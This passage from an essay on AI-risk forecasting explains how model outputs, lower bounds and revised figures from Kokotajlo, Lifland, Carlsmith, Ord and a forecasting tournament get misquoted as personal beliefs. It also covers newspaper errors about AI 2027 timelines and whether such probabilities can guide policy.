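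All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo had previously given the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

METR's report was the biggest single influence on the change, and much of that report is expert judgement. METR was estimating how fast research is going now, not when the milestones will arrive, so relying on its report is not strictly deference. But an error in METR's estimate would affect all the forecasters at once, and most of the methods in the table.

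The new forecasts also weaken the case for Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes. A Superhuman AI Researcher must be able to do everything an Automated Coder can, so if one arrived in 2027, it would mean he was wrong to move the Automated Coder's date from late 2030 to mid-2032. In December, the lesson of the 2025 model seemed to be that forecasters should expect delays, but eleven months later the new model's dates had turned out to be too late.

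As in August, these dates are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters want such a slowdown and call for an immediate industry-wide pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development, followed by an international agreement.

Others who read the same evidence did not reach the same conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the change was in the right direction but put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if AI systems were nowhere near that level by the end of 2028 without anyone having slowed them down. He also thought many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their research was going.

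## What goes wrong when a model's output is quoted as a belief

People who quote a model's output as its author's belief tend to make one of four mistakes. They leave out the condition that the model's argument is sound, treat a lower bound as a best estimate, repeat a figure that the author has since revised, or list outputs and beliefs together. They can make all of these mistakes even if they copy the numbers correctly.

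### Missing conditions and lower bounds

A reader who never sees the condition "if the argument is sound" will be more confident than the author was. For example, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 simulations gave at most a 4% chance that AI would speed up research by November as much as METR then estimated. A reader could have mistaken this for the forecasters' own probability. But Lifland and Halstead had both said that they allowed for unknown faults in the model, though neither gave a number for this question.

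People who quote an estimate can also drop conditions that its author stated openly. After the 2022 persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely human extinction was if AGI had arrived by 2070. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% with the condition and 0.225% without it. The AI experts' medians were 6% and 2%. A reporter who quoted the superforecasters' 1% without the condition would overstate their median forecast more than fourfold. The follow-up question also left out the tournament question's requirement that AI cause the extinction.

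Readers can mistake a lower bound, such as Carlsmith's 5%, for a best estimate. He would have added only a point or two for catastrophes outside his premises, but his reply to Rob Bensinger allowed that they might be half of the risk. If they were, the total would be about 10%, and a funder who budgeted for 5% would be planning for half the risk. Readers can't fix this by adding a standard margin to every product of premise probabilities, because some products already overstate the probability of the claim people attach to them.

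### Old figures and mixed lists

Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to "more than 10%" in May 2022. Hadshar's post on a tournament that ended that October still lists him at 5%. The old figure is easier to cite because it comes with six premises, while the new one was given in a single sentence with no calculation.

*Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, a page on a third-party wiki, gives both numbers but attributes the change to "faster-than-expected capability progress". Carlsmith thought it simpler to say he had been wrong. A reader of the wiki would expect his estimate to rise with each impressive new AI system, but there is less reason to expect that if he was mostly correcting an inconsistency between his own numbers.

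Lists of estimates can also mix people's own judgements with figures they have adjusted toward other people's views. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gave Elon Musk's estimate as about 20%, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's as 10–25%, Hinton's as 10–20%, and AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's as 99.99%. Axios warned readers that some people mean extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. It did not mention that Hinton had once explained his range as the result of moving toward other people's lower estimates. If Musk's 20% is his own judgement, the list makes him and Hinton appear to agree, although Hinton's own judgement in 2024 was above 50%.

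Two parties can look close together or far apart depending on whether a list quotes the product of their premises or their stated overall probabilities. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's premises multiply to 44% and 30%, a gap of 14 points, but their stated probabilities were 65% and 30%, a gap of 35 points. Carlsmith and the Good Judgment panel instead look further apart when the list uses the product of the panel's premises. Carlsmith's 5% is 25 times the 0.2% that the panel's median premises imply, but only five times the 1% that the panel stated.

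Hadshar's list of extinction forecasts mixes at least four kinds of number. The tournament figures are medians of people's beliefs, Ord's 10% is one person's judgement, and Carlsmith's 5% is a product of several probabilities. Hadshar inferred the 5.8% for the Future Fund, a grant-maker, from the fund's other numbers by assuming that the probability of AGI rises in a straight line from 2043 to 2100. The 1.4% comes from the fund's "lower prize threshold", a level to which somebody had to persuade the fund to win money, so it may not be anyone's estimate. Hadshar explains most of this in notes and warns that definitions and deadlines differ, but anyone who copies the list without the notes leaves out these caveats.

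### The 14% figure

Hadshar's table also attributes about 14% by 2070 to Carlsmith in the row for AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The tournament's medians for 2100 appear next to it, at 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. This makes Carlsmith seem to agree with the experts and to be more than six times as worried as the superforecasters.

Hadshar's note explains that the 13.5% figure is the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise, allowing for his doubts about the first three. It is the product of his probabilities for the four premises. The fourth premise is about more than $1 trillion of damage, and Carlsmith never estimated the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the world economy many trillions of dollars and killed well under 1% of people, so damage on that scale doesn't imply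 deaths on the scale that the tournament asked about.

Carlsmith could consistently have given at most a 13.5% probability to mass death by the route his premises describe, because any power-seeking AI system that killed 800 million people would also do more than $1 trillion of damage. His actual probability might have been far lower, and it can't be calculated from the later premises, because people might survive a permanent loss of power, and hundreds of millions might die in a disaster after which humanity regained control. The tournament's question also covered AI-caused deaths that didn't involve power-seeking systems, which could raise the total probability.

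Putting the 14% above his 5% for extinction also wrongly suggests that he thought a little over a third of AI disasters with mass deaths would end in extinction. The ratio of the two figures is his probability that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into an existential catastrophe (0.40 × 0.95, or 38%), and an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone.

The superforecasters on the Good Judgment panel put the first four premises at about 10%. Hadshar's method could produce a table in which superforecasters give a 10% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity, nearly five times the chance the tournament's superforecasters gave when asked directly.

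### *AI 2027* as a prediction

In the foreword to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario their "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures". Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, announced it on Astral Codex Ten in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027*, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025 the team added a note to the foreword to say that they didn't know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year when they published, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

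The modal year is the most likely one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% in 2030 or later, with no later year above 10%. Her modal year is 2027, yet she is 80% confident that AGI will not arrive that year. Her median year is 2029, when the running total passes 50%.

In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released its new model, several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their prediction. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine *Inc.*, opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now forecast superintelligence in 2034. In the scenario, AI kills nearly everyone in only one of the two endings, and that happens in 2030. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that he was rethinking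 "the Timeline for Humanity's End", although the new model gives no date for that.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful. It described 2027 as the most likely year and attributed the new dates to the model. It quoted Kokotajlo saying that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and that he now said "around 2030". But it presented 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence, replacing 2027.

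The AI Futures Project answered these reports in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Newspapers had compared the old modal year with a date from the new model, implying that the new date was Kokotajlo's view. That date came from running the model with each input set to Lifland's median.

The project also warned that a run with every input at its median can give a very different date from the median of thousands of runs, as happened in Lifland's case. In January 2026 his own median for AGI was January 2035. He said this was a year and a half earlier than the model's output, so the simulations' median must have been around the middle of 2036. The median date for superintelligence was later still, because superintelligence comes after AGI in every run. The 2034 date that newspapers reported was not the model's median, Kokotajlo's belief or Lifland's belief.

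| Figure | What it was |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The authors' modal year for AGI, April 2025 |
| 2028 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI, April 2025 |
| 2031 | Lifland's median for AGI, April 2025 |
| 2034 | Superintelligence in the new model with Lifland's median inputs |
| December 2030 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI, January 2026 |
| January 2035 | Lifland's median for AGI, January 2026 |

Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half, if a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as the project assumes. The newspapers' comparison made the shift look like seven years. A reader could easily have concluded that the scenario had collapsed or that AI progress had stalled, but neither author believed that.

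The authors are partly responsible. They put 2027 in the title, and they admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians or new modal year very prominently. Their website had stated that the dates it displayed used Lifland's inputs, but few reporters seem to have noticed. The team then switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs, which brings the displayed dates closer to the belief people attribute to him. But those dates are still a model output, and they would mislead readers again whenever he disagreed with the model.

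Errors can keep circulating after they have been corrected. In October 2026, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January because progress was slower than expected. According to the project's history of his forecasts, none of his medians between November 2020 and January 2026 was later than the end of 2030. In April 2026 he moved his forecast for automated coding earlier, so the article was wrong about both his median and the direction of his latest change.

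### When the belief comes first

Sometimes an author already holds a belief and offers a calculation to explain it. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at one in ten. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast that year, he said people could look at his 10% as about a 50% chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century and an 80% chance that we survive the transition in charge of our future. A 50% chance times a 20% chance of failure gives 10%. But he was explaining a number he already had after years of thinking about the subject, not reporting how he had calculated it.

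Whether a figure is a model's output or a belief matters when one of the factors changes. If Ord's 10% were the output of a two-premise model, new evidence that raised the first factor from 50% to 80% would raise the total to 16%. If he were surer of the 10% than of either factor, he might keep the 10%, decide he had been too pessimistic about the second factor, and lower it from 20% to 12.5%. Only he can say which he would do. A reader who prefers 80% can still multiply it by 20%, but the resulting 16% is her own estimate, not a correction of Ord's. The fact that the two factors multiply to 10% doesn't support his estimate, because he chose them to explain it.

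Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing *AI 2027* in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the team kept the dates because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland said the supplements on timelines and takeoff (the period from automated coding to superintelligence) were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning" and that the team had not worked out the numbers first and then copied them into the story.

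He and his co-authors also chose some details that they thought unlikely, because they had to pick something for the story. He recalled thinking there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals described in the scenario. If a story contains five independent details that are each 20% likely, the chance that all five come true is about 0.03%. An author can believe the outline of a story and still expect most of its details to be wrong.

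According to the project's history, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected. The model changed his belief as well as explaining it, so critics who later found mistakes in the simulations weakened only one of his reasons for expecting AGI soon.

### The case for quoting outputs

Critics of personal estimates have a good argument for quoting the output anyway, because other people can check it. Anyone who multiplies Carlsmith's six probabilities will get 5.1%. According to the wiki page on his argument, critics can identify which premises they reject instead of arguing with a "black-box estimate". Public premises also make misquotation easier to catch, since anybody can multiply four of his probabilities and see where the 14% came from. The outsider who examined the 2025 simulations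 could report errors in the code, but nobody could have checked Kokotajlo's intuition that way.

A personal adjustment can also hide a preference. An author who wants to alarm people, or to reassure investors, can move a calculated figure as far as he likes and call the result his considered judgement. In January 2026 Lifland's median for automated coding was about a year and a half later than his model's, while his median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's. He gave sensible reasons for both changes, but they don't show why either should be eighteen months rather than six or thirty. His allowance for unknown mistakes also now looks likely to have moved the coding date in the wrong direction.

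This argument is right about the adjustments, but the outputs deserve less trust than it implies. The same author chooses the inputs, where a preference may be harder to notice because the result looks like arithmetic. When a new AI system impressed Kokotajlo, he changed an input, so the model's output reflected his reaction. Carlsmith's output likewise reflects the doubts he included in his premises.

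Authors can make their adjustments checkable too. The IPCC's scientists adjusted their climate projections by a published method, and Halstead put some of his doubts into his simulation as explicit probabilities that readers can change. With adjustments like these, readers can reproduce both the model's output and the adjusted estimate. The critics' argument is therefore a good reason to publish outputs and quote them as outputs, but it doesn't support the claim that Carlsmith "believes" 5% or that Kokotajlo "expects" 2034.

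### Whether either number should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to both model-derived estimates and all-things-considered credences. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they distinguish three ways to estimate a risk: from the frequency of similar past events, as insurers do; from well-tested theory, as astronomers can for asteroids; and from people's judgement. AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so only judgement is left. They argue that a probability based on judgement alone is little more than a feeling with a number attached, and that nobody can measure forecasters' skill on unique or very rare events. Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises doesn't help, because each of those probabilities is also a judgement.

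They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can evaluate, and that a number reasonable people can reject is a poor reason. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Hinton partly agrees. Axios quotes him telling CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Some months earlier, Scott Alexander had answered the general objection in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that people who refuse to give a number still call things unlikely or quite possible, and that a percentage expresses the same opinion more clearly. This is a good defence of stating credences, but it does not show that the opinions are accurate, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

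To address the problem of measuring skill, the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar reports that the people who did best at this gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts, who were only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the experts. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters, who scored better than the experts, are a small social group and may simply know each other's opinions well. She cites some evidence that good reciprocal scorers are also accurate about the near future, but it is unclear whether this extends to events decades away, so the method does not resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

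Another tournament result suggests that some decisions don't need an accurate number. The experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 more researchers, among several catastrophic risks. When the organisers asked how to spend $50 billion if nobody were yet working on any of these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Small additions to safety research may therefore be the sort of policy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A ban on training more capable AI systems is harder to justify to someone who puts the risk at 0.4% than to someone who puts it at 10%, so in that debate it matters which kind of number a politician is quoting and how much to trust it.

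### What to state beside a number

The AI Futures Project now labels its figures more carefully than most of the people who quote them. Its January clarification lists the authors' forecasts of what will happen in the world in separate rows from the models' outputs, with separate columns for modal years, medians and single runs with median inputs. Since August, Lifland and colleagues have stated in the same sentence as their forecasts that these assume nobody deliberately slows AI development. They were also clearer about their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox explain that he offers it as a proposal for a slower path and "not a prediction", and they give his median date separately.

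Companies are often vaguer about their credences. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines what probability Anthropic gives to its forecast. Some of the company's statements, such as those that begin "we expect", sound like more than 50%, while others sound weaker. Without a stated probability, outsiders can learn little from a missed date about how well the company forecasts, since it could say it only meant that the date was plausible.

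An author who publishes a number should say what event it covers, by when, on what conditions, and whether it is a model's output, an independent impression or a final belief. Aird usually says which kind he is giving, and it takes only a few words. If the output and the belief differ, the author should print them together, because reporters will copy whichever is easier to find. She should also date her figures and, if she changes her mind, put the new figure next to the old one wherever the old one appears. If Carlsmith had written a revised probability beside each of his six premises in 2022, people reprinting the premises would probably have copied the new numbers too.

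A reporter can usually find out whether a number is a model's output or its author's own belief by asking the author. It also helps to compare the same statistic for the same person at both dates. On that basis, the news in January was that Kokotajlo gave even odds of AGI by the end of 2030, after saying 2028 the previous April.
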